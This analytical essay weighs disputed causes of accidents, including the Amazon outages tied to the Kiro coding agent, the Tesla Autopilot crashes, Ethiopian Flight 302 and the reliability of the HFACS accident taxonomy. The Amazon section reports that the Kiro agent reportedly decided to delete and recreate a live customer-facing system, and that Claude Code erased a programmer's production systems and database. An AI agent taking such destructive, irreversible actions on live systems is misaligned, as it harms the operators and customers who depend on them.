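Amazon nevertheless said that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". The second claim explains why the outage was large, but not why the engineer made the error. By Amazon's own description, the engineer made it partly because an AI tool gave bad advice.

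### Permission, choice and frequency

People arguing about these outages often treated three different claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| The permission was a but-for cause of the Kiro outage | The role as it was and as Amazon intended it, and a check that the intended role would have refused the deletion | Amazon's statement that the role was misconfigured |
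| Kiro's choice was a but-for cause | Kiro's instructions and log, and what engineers with the same role would have done | Anonymous accounts of what Kiro did |
| AI tools make such outages more frequent | Failure rates for similar changes made with and without AI | Anonymous accounts of a trend, and software vendors' studies of code quality |

The claim that the role was broader than expected has the best support, because Amazon can inspect the role and nobody has challenged its description. But the extra permissions would not have mattered if the intended role also allowed the deletion.

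The claim about Kiro's choice is plausible but rests on a short phrase from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* noted that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem of the outage, which may contain details that outsiders lack. Researchers could also rerun the agent with a different permission or model. Both claims may be true, just as the claims about the operator and the software in Tempe probably were.

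A single outage cannot show how often AI-assisted changes fail. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes, half of them with AI, and 30 cause a failure. If 15 of those failures involved AI, the AI-assisted changes failed at the same rate as the others. If 20 did, AI-assisted changes failed 4 percent of the time and the others 2 percent. The comparison is fair only if the changes made with and without AI were similarly difficult.

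Engadget reported that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. At that level of use, AI tools would turn up in many outages even if they caused none of them, which is a point in Amazon's favour. But the company's count of one incident in March then looks low. Amazon may have counted a tool as "involved" only when it had contributed to the error, but in that case it would be hard to justify calling the cause unrelated to AI.

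Outages could increase even if AI does not make each change riskier. If AI lets engineers make twice as many changes at the same failure rate, customers will see twice as many failures. Amazon was also cutting staff, and heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relayed developers' reports that critical incidents had increased since the company shed 16,000 jobs. Amazon denies a connection. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If so, heavier AI use and thinner staffing could each worsen the other's effects, and a count of incidents over time could not separate them.

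Nolan also cited figures from outside Amazon. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code. Apiiro found that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. CodeRabbit sells code review and Apiiro sells security software, so both profit when companies worry about AI code. Their figures also cover flaws in code, while the failures at Amazon reportedly came from an agent's action on a live system and from bad advice to an engineer.

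### What Amazon changed

Safeguards take time and money, so they offer some evidence of what a company thinks went wrong. They are not proof, because investigators often find and fix faults that had nothing to do with the accident.

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the live systems that customers use. This could mean that a colleague checks who gets access, which closely matches the stated cause, or that a colleague checks each change, which would also guard against an agent acting alone, the danger the senior employee had described. Quinn took the rule to cover AI-generated changes in particular, but Amazon did not say that. The company mentioned "numerous safeguards" but named only this one, so customers who use Kiro cannot tell whether it now treats deletions differently.

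Amazon made larger changes to its procedures in March. Canadian Occupational Safety described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 of the most important retail systems. Their engineers had to obtain extra approvals, document code changes more fully and pass automated reliability checks. The rules apply however an engineer makes a change, and they fit Amazon's complaint that its systems let one error spread too far.

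The internal documents also point to AI. According to Roytburg, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times reported that he also wanted senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Extra approvals for everyone who changes a critical system would be consistent with that denial and would still cover many AI-assisted changes.

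Amazon separately said it had "updated internal guidance" after the wiki incident. This may mean that someone corrected the page, that engineers now have to verify what an AI tool tells them, or both. Correcting the page would fix one piece of bad advice, but the tool could still draw on other outdated pages.

### The interests behind each account

AWS generates around 60 percent of Amazon's operating profit, according to The Decoder, and sells Kiro by subscription. If Amazon blames a misconfigured role, customers need to check their own settings, and Kiro can stay as it is. If Amazon also blames Kiro's choice to delete a live system, customers will expect it to change the product. A company can benefit from this without lying, by selecting the cause that suits it from several true ones and calling the rest coincidence.

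Quinn argued that Amazon's conduct revealed its priorities. AWS publishes terse technical notices after ordinary outages, and he could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of one. But coverage of ordinary outages may give it less reason to complain. Quinn also earns part of his living from a newsletter that mocks AWS, though he thinks the company usually owns up to its failures well. Engadget noted that Amazon blamed a 15-hour outage in October 2025 on a bug in its own automation software. That supports his view that the company usually owns up to failures, and also his argument about its priorities, because Amazon was willing to blame software when the fault did not reflect on an AI product.

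Amazon credits AI for successes more readily than it blames AI for failures. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, an article on Amazon's site, Goldberg (2026) attributed every line of a new product's code to autonomous agents. People could have written that code, but the company did not call the agents' involvement a coincidence. In August, InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reported that Amazon was offering a system in which Kiro agents investigate incidents and carry out other work "without active supervision". Selling such a system depends on customers believing that unsupervised agents are safe.

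The employees had their own interests. Amazon had announced about 30,000 job cuts since October and was tracking how much its staff used AI, and "user error" put the blame on engineers. An account that blamed management for pushing AI too hard would have suited many of them better. But they also risked their jobs by talking, and some may have known more about the outages than the people who wrote Amazon's statements. Their quotations are stronger evidence that Kiro acted without supervision than that AI had made outages more common, since an engineer can see an agent delete something but needs company-wide data to know a failure rate. By November Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results over how much AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

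An AI agent that breaks its maker's own systems makes a better news story than a badly configured role. The Kiro story spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a site that ranks technology news. In March, *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* (Harvey, 2026) correctly quoted the internal phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes", but its headline made a different claim, which Amazon had denied the day before.

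The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the Kiro dispute without resolving it. A human editor gave both sides' accounts in the description, and one of the five attached reports is Amazon's rebuttal. A program classified the main cause as "AI", but as with the Minab entry, that label describes only what the reports present as the cause.

Alexey Grigorev, a programmer with no product to defend, gave a fuller explanation of a similar failure. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when it erased his website's live systems and a database holding years of course data. According to Nolan, a setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and execute the changes itself, he had removed the checks that should have stopped it. His account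 covers his own error, the agent's action and the missing approval step between them, which Amazon left out.

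## Two crashes on which official investigators disagreed

Government accident investigators differed in their published findings on both a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 and the crash of an Ethiopian airliner in 2019. Such investigators usually see the records and publish their reasoning, so they should agree more often than the outsiders who tried to explain Amazon's outages. The two crashes show what expert bodies disagree about, but not how often they disagree, because both crashes are well known partly for those differences.

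### Williston, Florida

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, into the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Drivers using it are supposed to watch the road the whole time.

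The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the NTSB both investigated the crash and gave nearly the same account of it. The driver did not brake or steer. NHTSA calculated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, and the NTSB put the upper limit at 10.4 seconds.

The car did not warn him or brake either. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that Tesla's emergency braking worked only if the camera and the radar both detected a threat. The camera system recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither the images nor the direction of travel. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their systems, and none had designed one to brake for crossing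 traffic.

NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017. It "did not identify any defects in the design or performance" of the braking system or Autopilot, but added that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no defect existed. Eight months later, the NTSB adopted *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), which gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with "the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The NTSB said Autopilot's design had contributed to the car driver's overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task".

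### A legal defect or a way to prevent the next crash

NHTSA can make a carmaker recall its cars, so it has to decide whether they have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A carmaker can challenge that decision in court. NHTSA's inquiry looked for a trend across 43,781 cars. The NTSB had to explain one crash and recommend ways to prevent another, and its recommendations are not binding. The NTSB can therefore call a design a contributing factor without showing that the company broke the law. Its report summarises NHTSA's conclusion that there was no defect and does not dispute it.

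Because of these different jobs, the two agencies treated road type differently. Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could turn it on almost anywhere with clear lane markings. The highway near Williston had junctions and private driveways. NHTSA recorded that the software did not restrict road types and that the driver was responsible for choosing suitable ones. The NTSB pointed out that the car could already detect what kind of road it was on, and recommended that carmakers prevent their systems from operating on unsuitable roads. One Board member, Christopher Hart, added that few owners read the manual and that this road was arguably a highway.

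The difference in mandate doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a carmaker can be legally responsible for misuse. NHTSA cited a 1975 federal appeals court ruling under which a risk from foreseeable abuse by owners may count as a defect. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and ordered Tesla to explain what misuse its engineers had considered, which included drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk.

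The NTSB found that the main safeguard, which measured whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, was ineffective. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of that time. The car displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and a brief touch was enough to restart the warning sequence. The NTSB noted that a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The two agencies therefore disagreed about whether the safeguard worked, and more data could help settle that question.

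Some of the evidence on each side was weak. NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed automatic steering. But NHTSA included miles driven with the feature off, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) challenged the figure.

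The Board's probable cause also has a gap. It attributes the driver's inattention to overreliance, but the Board found that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. Overreliance is plausible because he had driven with his hands off the wheel earlier in the trip. But people also get distracted in cars with no automation, and damage to his phone and a laptop left it unclear whether he was using them. Both agencies also depended on data from Tesla, so their agreement about the last few seconds is not fully independent.

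### How regulators' treatment of driver assistance changed

In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again named the two drivers in the probable cause. But it now listed Autopilot's design as contributing to the crash itself, along with Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. In June 2020 NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that it had still not determined that "a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted".

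NHTSA opened one the following year, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the investigators' review of 956 crashes, more than half of which carmakers had reported under a federal order. In 211, a Tesla had run into something in its path. Investigators could time the approach in 109 of these, and in 59 of those the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. Drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. NHTSA concluded that the design "was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement" and that a finding of a safety defect was appropriate. One of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Williston,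 with the car striking the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway.

NHTSA's mandate was the same in 2017 and 2024, so it cannot explain why the agency reached opposite conclusions. In 2017 NHTSA judged Tesla's braking to be in line with the rest of the industry. In 2024 it had far more crashes to examine, and it instead compared how carmakers kept drivers engaged, calling Tesla an "industry outlier". It also said the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, whereas it had treated the name as outside the scope of its first inquiry.

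This supports the NTSB's 2017 view of the steering-wheel check, but a collection of crashes leaves out drivers who looked up in time to avoid one. NHTSA also acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data made the true crash rate with Autopilot uncertain. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police.

By 2026 NHTSA was examining whether failing to alert the driver in time makes a system defective. In March the agency upgraded an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes they reviewed, the software warned that its cameras'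 view was impaired only immediately before impact, or not at all. In July the agency sent Tesla more questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The NTSB's own ordering of causes has changed much less. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, hit stationary cars and killed three people. In both, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due partly to overreliance on the system, and listed the shortcomings of Ford's systems as contributing factors. Ford tracked the driver's eyes with a camera, which was an improvement on measuring force on the steering wheel, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the timer.

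The Board addressed two of its six new recommendations to Ford, four to the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, which is part of the department, and none to drivers. It also blamed poor crash data on "inaction" by the department and NHTSA. NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024, but as the regulator it is awkwardly placed to judge whether weak regulation contributed to a crash. An independent investigator can include the regulator's failings among the causes.

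### Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The 737 MAX had an automated trim system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which uses a small vane to measure the angle at which air meets the wing. The sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. Five months earlier, another 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610, had crashed in Indonesia in a similar way.

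MCAS followed fixed rules set by Boeing's engineers and did not learn from data. The crash is still relevant to AI because investigators had to weigh the role of a machine that acted on false information against the role of people who had little time to understand and overrule it. Nobody seriously disputed what MCAS had done. A machine-learning system's behaviour is harder to reconstruct, so investigators may also disagree about what it did.

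Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the inquiry. The NTSB took part because Boeing is American, and France's air accident investigator, the BEA, took part because the Ethiopians had sent the flight recorders to Paris. All three follow the same international rules, Annex 13, and investigate in order to prevent accidents, so they were answering the same question, unlike NHTSA and the NTSB after Williston.

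Ethiopian investigators published their final report on December 23, 2022. Airways summarised it as blaming only MCAS's uncommanded inputs. The NTSB explained that Annex 13 lets participating countries comment on a draft and ask the lead investigators to append any comments they reject. The NTSB had commented on two drafts, mostly about human factors. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reported that the final report left out these comments and differed significantly from the draft. The NTSB and the BEA then published their comments themselves, but anyone who reads only the official report will miss the disagreement.

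### The crew's performance

The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down and wanted the probable cause to include this. According to AVweb, the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate management of the emergency, with the airline's failure to prepare the crew as a contributing factor.

The BEA considered the crew's performance "insufficiently addressed", especially in the period before MCAS first activated. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA said the pilots had not applied checklists, had used the autopilot contrary to procedures and had not reduced thrust. They had also made inadequate use of the electric trim, which could have relieved the heavy forces on their controls. The BEA's focus on the period before MCAS activated is useful because MCAS cannot have caused anything the pilots did then, although the failed sensor may have.

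These points are stronger evidence that the pilots departed from procedures than that following the procedures would have saved the aircraft. The pilots' handling of thrust and trim bears most directly on the outcome, because a fast aircraft is harder to control by hand. To show that this handling was a but-for cause, investigators would need to establish that a crew who handled both correctly, with the same false readings and alarms, would probably have recovered.

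The Ethiopian investigators defended the crew partly by citing their finding that flight crews had lacked documentation about MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. But an airline can receive a document without its pilots reading it or practising what it describes. If the information never reached the pilots, the airline's training needed to be examined, as the American and French agencies were asking.

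The BEA complained that the Ethiopian investigators had not analysed the reasons for the crew's behaviour, including their training, their experience and the way the company taught its pilots. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* went further and reported that some people involved in the inquiry thought pilot performance had played an even greater role than the aircraft's design. That is harder to support than the claim that the crew's handling mattered at all, because MCAS kept creating the emergency that the crew were failing to manage.

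### Why the sensor failed

The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to "production quality defects", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The American and French investigators thought instead that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off.

The Ethiopians rejected a bird strike because they had found no physical trace of one, such as a dead bird near the flight path. The NTSB replied that nobody had recovered the sensor, and that the two sides had made only a partial search, a week after the crash, according to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*. The absence of a dead bird is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that such a search had a one in five chance of finding traces of a bird that really had hit the sensor. An investigator who began by thinking a bird strike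 as likely as not should still put its probability at about 44 percent after finding nothing:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The NTSB said it had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence for a bird strike and that they had left it out of the final report. This and the BEA's agreement make a bird strike the better-supported explanation, but it remains an inference because nobody could examine the broken part. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, investigators were able to take apart an angle-of-attack sensor that mechanics had removed from the aircraft before its last flight.

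Whether a bird or a production defect broke the sensor has little effect on the case against MCAS, because an aircraft should not push its own nose towards the ground when one sensor fails for either reason. But the cause does affect which precautions are needed. If it was a production defect, airlines need to inspect other sensors from the same maker. If it was a bird, those inspections would find nothing, and engineers should concentrate on making the aircraft tolerate the loss of a sensor.

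### What each country had at stake

The Ethiopian investigators were examining an airline that their own government owns. A finding against the crew would have led to questions about the airline's training. A bird strike during take-off might also have raised questions about an Ethiopian airport, whereas a production defect pointed to a foreign manufacturer. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the NTSB and the American aviation regulator, told AviationPros that the report "smacks of their attempts to sweep under the carpet" failings by the crew and airline. He said he fully accepted Boeing's responsibility for the 737 MAX crashes.

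The United States also had a stake in the findings, because Boeing is one of its largest exporters and a federal agency had certified the 737 MAX as safe. The NTSB is independent of both, but many Americans would have welcomed a finding that put part of the blame on a foreign crew and airline. Ethiopia had sent the recorders to Paris so that an agency outside the manufacturer's country would read them.

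The BEA's position is therefore the most informative. A report that blamed Boeing alone would have suited Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, which has its headquarters in France, but the BEA agreed with the NTSB on both the crew and the sensor. France did have some interest in agreeing, since a French company helps make the 737 MAX's engines and French manufacturers also build aircraft that depend on automation. Even so, national interest explains France's position less well than it explains those of the other two countries.

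Indonesia also had an airline and a regulator to protect, but the Lion Air inquiry shows that such interests need not decide the result. The NTSB told the Senate Commerce Committee that its staff had access to all the data and took part in every aspect of the Indonesian investigation. The Indonesians' final report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 more. The recipients included Lion Air, Indonesia's aviation regulator and Boeing.

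### Facts, mandates and the choice of causes

| Disagreement | Type | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Tesla's steering-wheel check kept drivers attentive | Fact | NHTSA's 2024 review supports the NTSB |
| Why Flight 302's sensor failed | Fact | A bird strike is more likely, but nobody recovered the sensor |
| Whether better handling would have saved Flight 302 | Fact | Unsettled; departures from procedure do not prove it |
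| "No defect" against "design contributed" at Williston | Mostly mandate | Both could be true in 2017 |
| Whether to name the crew in Flight 302's probable cause | Choice of causes | Depends partly on whether they could have recovered |

Investigators can disagree without any of them being wrong, unless they disagree about facts. NHTSA's 2017 finding and the NTSB's look contradictory in a database with a single "cause" column, but most of the contradiction disappears if the editor also records what each agency had to decide. A database containing only NHTSA's answer would have left out the design problem for seven years.

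Investigators can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which causes to name. Even if simulations proved that a well-trained crew could have saved Flight 302, the Ethiopians could still argue that Boeing should never have sold an aircraft that needed such a rescue, and that the crew's errors belong in the body of the report rather than among the causes. The NTSB could reply that the people in control had a duty to act, an argument that also supports its Tempe finding. Either choice is defensible if the report explains the other factors fully. The BEA complained that the Ethiopian report did not, which left an airline's training department with little to learn about why the pilots had acted as they did.

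## Trained coders applying the same accident taxonomy

The agencies that investigated Flight 302 each decided which causes to name and how to word them. A taxonomy, or fixed list of categories, removes some of that freedom and should make accidents easier to compare. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is the human-error taxonomy that accident analysts use most. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it in the late 1990s and first tried it on US military aviation accidents. Researchers have since repeatedly tested whether trained coders agree when they apply it to the same material.

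### Four levels and 19 categories

Shappell and Wiegmann based HFACS on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up like holes in slices of cheese. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) explains how HFACS classifies these weaknesses. A coder takes one causal factor at a time, such as "the operator misread the gauge", and assigns it to one of four levels and then to a category within that level. The Tempe crash would have factors at every level.

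| Level | Categories | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 5: three kinds of error, two kinds of violation | The operator looks at her phone |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 7, covering surroundings, the operator's condition and teamwork | Complacency; the design of the car's software |
| Unsafe supervision | 4 | Supervisors leave video of operators unchecked |
| Organisational influences | 3 | Uber's safety culture |

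Even this crash would be hard to code. In HFACS, a violation is "routine" if people in authority tolerate it and "exceptional" if they do not. Uber banned phone use but seldom checked for it, so Vasquez's violation could be either. The decision to cut the crew from two people to one could count as poor planning by supervisors or as a staffing decision by senior managers, which are at different levels of HFACS.

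HFACS also has only one category for the design of equipment, controls and displays, "technological environment", which it lists among the preconditions for a person's unsafe act. The changing labels, the one-second delay and the decision to switch off Volvo's brakes would probably all go there. That is reasonable in a list of human factors, but a tally of mixed failures made with HFACS would separate five kinds of operator misconduct and hardly distinguish one software fault from another.

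### Sorting 95 statements

In a dissertation, Ergai tested the original HFACS categories with far more coders than earlier studies had used, and Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) published the results in a journal article. The coders were 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course. Each sorted 95 one-sentence statements, five for each of the 19 categories. Most statements described a single causal factor that Ergai had drawn from real accident reports.

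On average, two coders chose the same level for 85 percent of the statements and the same category for 69 percent. Ergai also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of coders, and got 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. Krippendorff considers data reliable at 0.8 or above and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, so the categories only just reached his lower threshold.

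Coders' agreement on single categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. It was highest for the physical environment and for supervisors' failure to correct a known problem. It was lowest for decision errors, inappropriate planning of operations, inadequate supervision, violations by supervisors, and skill-based errors, which are slips and lapses in familiar tasks. Some of these five are also among the most heavily used categories. In Ergai's review of earlier research, skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act in most industries, decision errors often came second, and inadequate supervision was the most common failure at its level of the taxonomy.

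The statements that split the coders show what they were disagreeing about.

| Statement, shortened | Most common code | Next most common code |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical monorail trains confused the operator | Perceptual error, 58% | Technological environment, 26% |
| A captain kept fishing despite a forecast of severe weather | Decision error, 40% | Violation by a supervisor, 22% |
| A technical worker lacked the skills for the job | Physical or mental limitation, 50% | Management of resources, 16% |
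| The plant's layout forced workers off the designated routes | Technological environment, 35% | Physical environment, 29% |

Some coders blamed the unskilled worker's limitations and others blamed whoever allocated the staff, although they had all read the same sentence. The two codes lead to different remedies. The monorail statement describes a small mixed failure, because it names both a design and a person's mistake, but coders could give only one answer. Ergai recognised the problem and repeated the analysis without three such compound statements. Agreement rose by only one percentage point, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

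The dissertation calls the unreliable categories "the cause for considerable concern", while the abstract of the journal article reports that HFACS is reliable and mentions "additional opportunities for improving HFACS training". Shappell and Wiegmann are among the article's authors, and the company HFACS Inc. had trained the coders, but Ergai kept the instructors away from the survey, and anyone can check the numbers. The article's verdict is more favourable because it gives more weight to the average than to the weak categories.

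### Agreement about what did not happen

The US military uses its own version of HFACS, with 147 finer "nanocodes", such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence", added to give investigators more detail about what to fix. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, the human-factors researcher Paul O'Connor (2008) tested this version on 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers and had practised with the system for two hours. Each read a summary of one of two real accidents and marked every nanocode that applied.

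Only seven nanocodes were chosen by at least half of the aviators for the aeroplane accident, and only ten for the helicopter accident. None of these reached O'Connor's threshold for acceptable agreement. Among the codes that most aviators rejected, 72 percent reached it for the aeroplane accident and 88 percent for the helicopter accident.

The threshold was strict, requiring about 89 percent of raters to give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. One code for poor oversight failed although 88 percent had chosen it. But most of the other codes fell far short. For example, exactly half of the aviators chose "Caution/warning ignored."

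O'Connor also had two psychologists agree on a reference list of codes for each accident. The aviators matched it significantly more often than chance on only 15 of the 47 codes the psychologists had selected, and significantly disagreed with it on 17. O'Connor suggested that this was because many codes overlap, though the psychologists could also have been wrong. For example, the official definition of complacency includes "an attitude of overconfidence", but overconfidence also has its own code. Two aviators may therefore hold the same view of a pilot but pick different codes.

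Two later studies found the same pattern. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 officers coded an incident after an interview with someone involved. Their average kappa was 0.75, which most researchers would call good, but at least half of them agreed on only 22.5 percent of the codes that anyone had selected, compared with 84.4 percent of the unselected ones. Real military investigators work in teams, so *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (O'Connor and Walker, 2011) divided 204 students into 30 mock investigation boards and gave them evidence from an accident. The corresponding figures were 14.6 and 91.0 percent, so discussion within each team did not make the teams agree with one another.

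A long list of codes makes this pattern likely. Suppose two coders each mark ten of the 147 nanocodes and have three in common. They agree about 133 codes, or 90 percent, but 130 of those are codes that neither marked. They share only three of the 17 causes that at least one of them found. Cohen's kappa for this pair is about 0.25. Another version of kappa, which assumes that a coder guessing at random would mark half the list, gives 0.81. According to Ergai, the 2010 study used that second version, which would explain how a kappa of 0.75 could accompany so little agreement on causes.

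### Why the studies disagree

Ergai's coders were given the causal factors, but investigators have to find them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2023) tells investigators to first "determine all factors that caused the mishap". Two people can read the same narrative and extract different factors before they start coding. Ergai cites earlier research in which agreement was about 10 percent lower when coders worked from actual reports. The drop can be much larger. In another study that Ergai describes, 11 Australian military air traffic controllers coded two whole incident reports with a local version of HFACS and agreed on 40 percent of categories. When four people recoded reports they had coded months earlier, they matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

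But coders can disagree even when the factors have already been identified for them. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) had three human-factors specialists and four air traffic controllers read 14 incident reports and code findings that had already been picked out. By Ergai's account, agreement on categories was 34.5 percent among the specialists and 36.1 percent among the controllers, so expertise in human error evidently did not help. Olsen's coders had taught themselves from a workbook, while Ergai's had attended a course, and Olsen's groups were so small that one unusual coder could have lowered the average. Ergai had also tested the 95 statements on graduate students and rewritten those that confused them, whereas real incident reports are not tested and revised this way.

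Broad categories nearly always produce more agreement than fine ones. Olsen's controllers agreed on the level 65 percent of the time, almost twice their figure for categories. *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers* had a similar result outside HFACS, where people who run outdoor activities could find and code causes at every level of the system but had trouble choosing the more detailed codes. However, a level such as "unsafe act" gives little guidance on what to change. O'Connor thought the military could cut its nanocodes by at least a third. According to UNSW, the Australian university where Olsen wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, Olsen improved the reliability of the Australian military's version by more than 20 percent by using a smaller list, made for one industry and with less psychological jargon.

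Agreement can also fade once training ends. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, trained three instructor pilots to classify 347 US Air Force reports on the most serious class of accident. The three agreed on 72 percent of codings in the last round of training, but on 53 percent in a random sample of the reports they rated afterwards. When they coded the same material again, each pilot matched their own earlier codings 79 to 93 percent of the time. Carelessness would have lowered those figures too, so each pilot had probably settled into a personal reading of the categories. An organisation with a single coder would get consistent results and not learn that another coder would have classified the accidents differently.

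Some studies of the original categories are more encouraging. Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, reported kappas between 0.44 and 0.83, depending on the category, for 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, reported kappas of about 0.64 in two studies, each with three trained analysts coding observations from heart operations. These results suggest that members of a small trained team can agree moderately well, but they don't show whether a different team would choose the same categories.

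### The dispute over what counts as reliable

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most had reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS, the system under review. Burnham (2017), a safety professional at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had listed O'Connor's three studies as "reliable", although their authors had attributed the good overall figures to codes that plainly did not apply. By Burnham's count, eight of the 14 papers did not specifically examine reliability, and five of the other six found HFACS unreliable.

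Shappell replied in the same issue that "Nanocodes are not HFACS", because organisations invent them for their own purposes. Disagreement about 147 military codes therefore does not, in Shappell's view, discredit the 19 HFACS categories. The review also found higher reliability where coders had more training and stayed closer to the original framework.

Shappell's distinction is sound, and Burnham did not consider the study by Ergai and colleagues, published the year before his letter, which is the strongest evidence for Shappell's position. But the distinction does not justify the review's label for O'Connor's studies or explain Olsen's results, which concerned the original categories. Shappell also took the letter as an accusation of intentional misrepresentation, but Burnham had attributed the error to an "overreliance" on overall figures.

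In October 2015 the Air Force stopped using the codes for its less serious ground accidents because they were unreliable. Shappell thought it imprudent to drop the whole framework when the Air Force could have cut some of the nanocodes instead. For counting causes across thousands of minor accidents, the evidence supports cutting nanocodes, since coders agree tolerably well on levels and on some categories. The evidence gives little support to a trend in decision errors, for example, unless the same coders worked on every year's reports.

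### What you look for is what you find

In all these tests, coders worked from evidence that had already been gathered, so they could not classify a cause that no investigator had looked for. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel argued in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals, that every manual contains a model of how accidents happen, whether or not it is stated. The model determines which facts investigators collect, which limits the causes they can report and therefore the problems the organisation sets out to fix. In all eight manuals, the model was a chain of cause and effect with some hidden weaknesses along the way. An investigator who follows such a manual will look for failures in that chain, and may miss an accident that arose because several parts, each working normally, combined badly.

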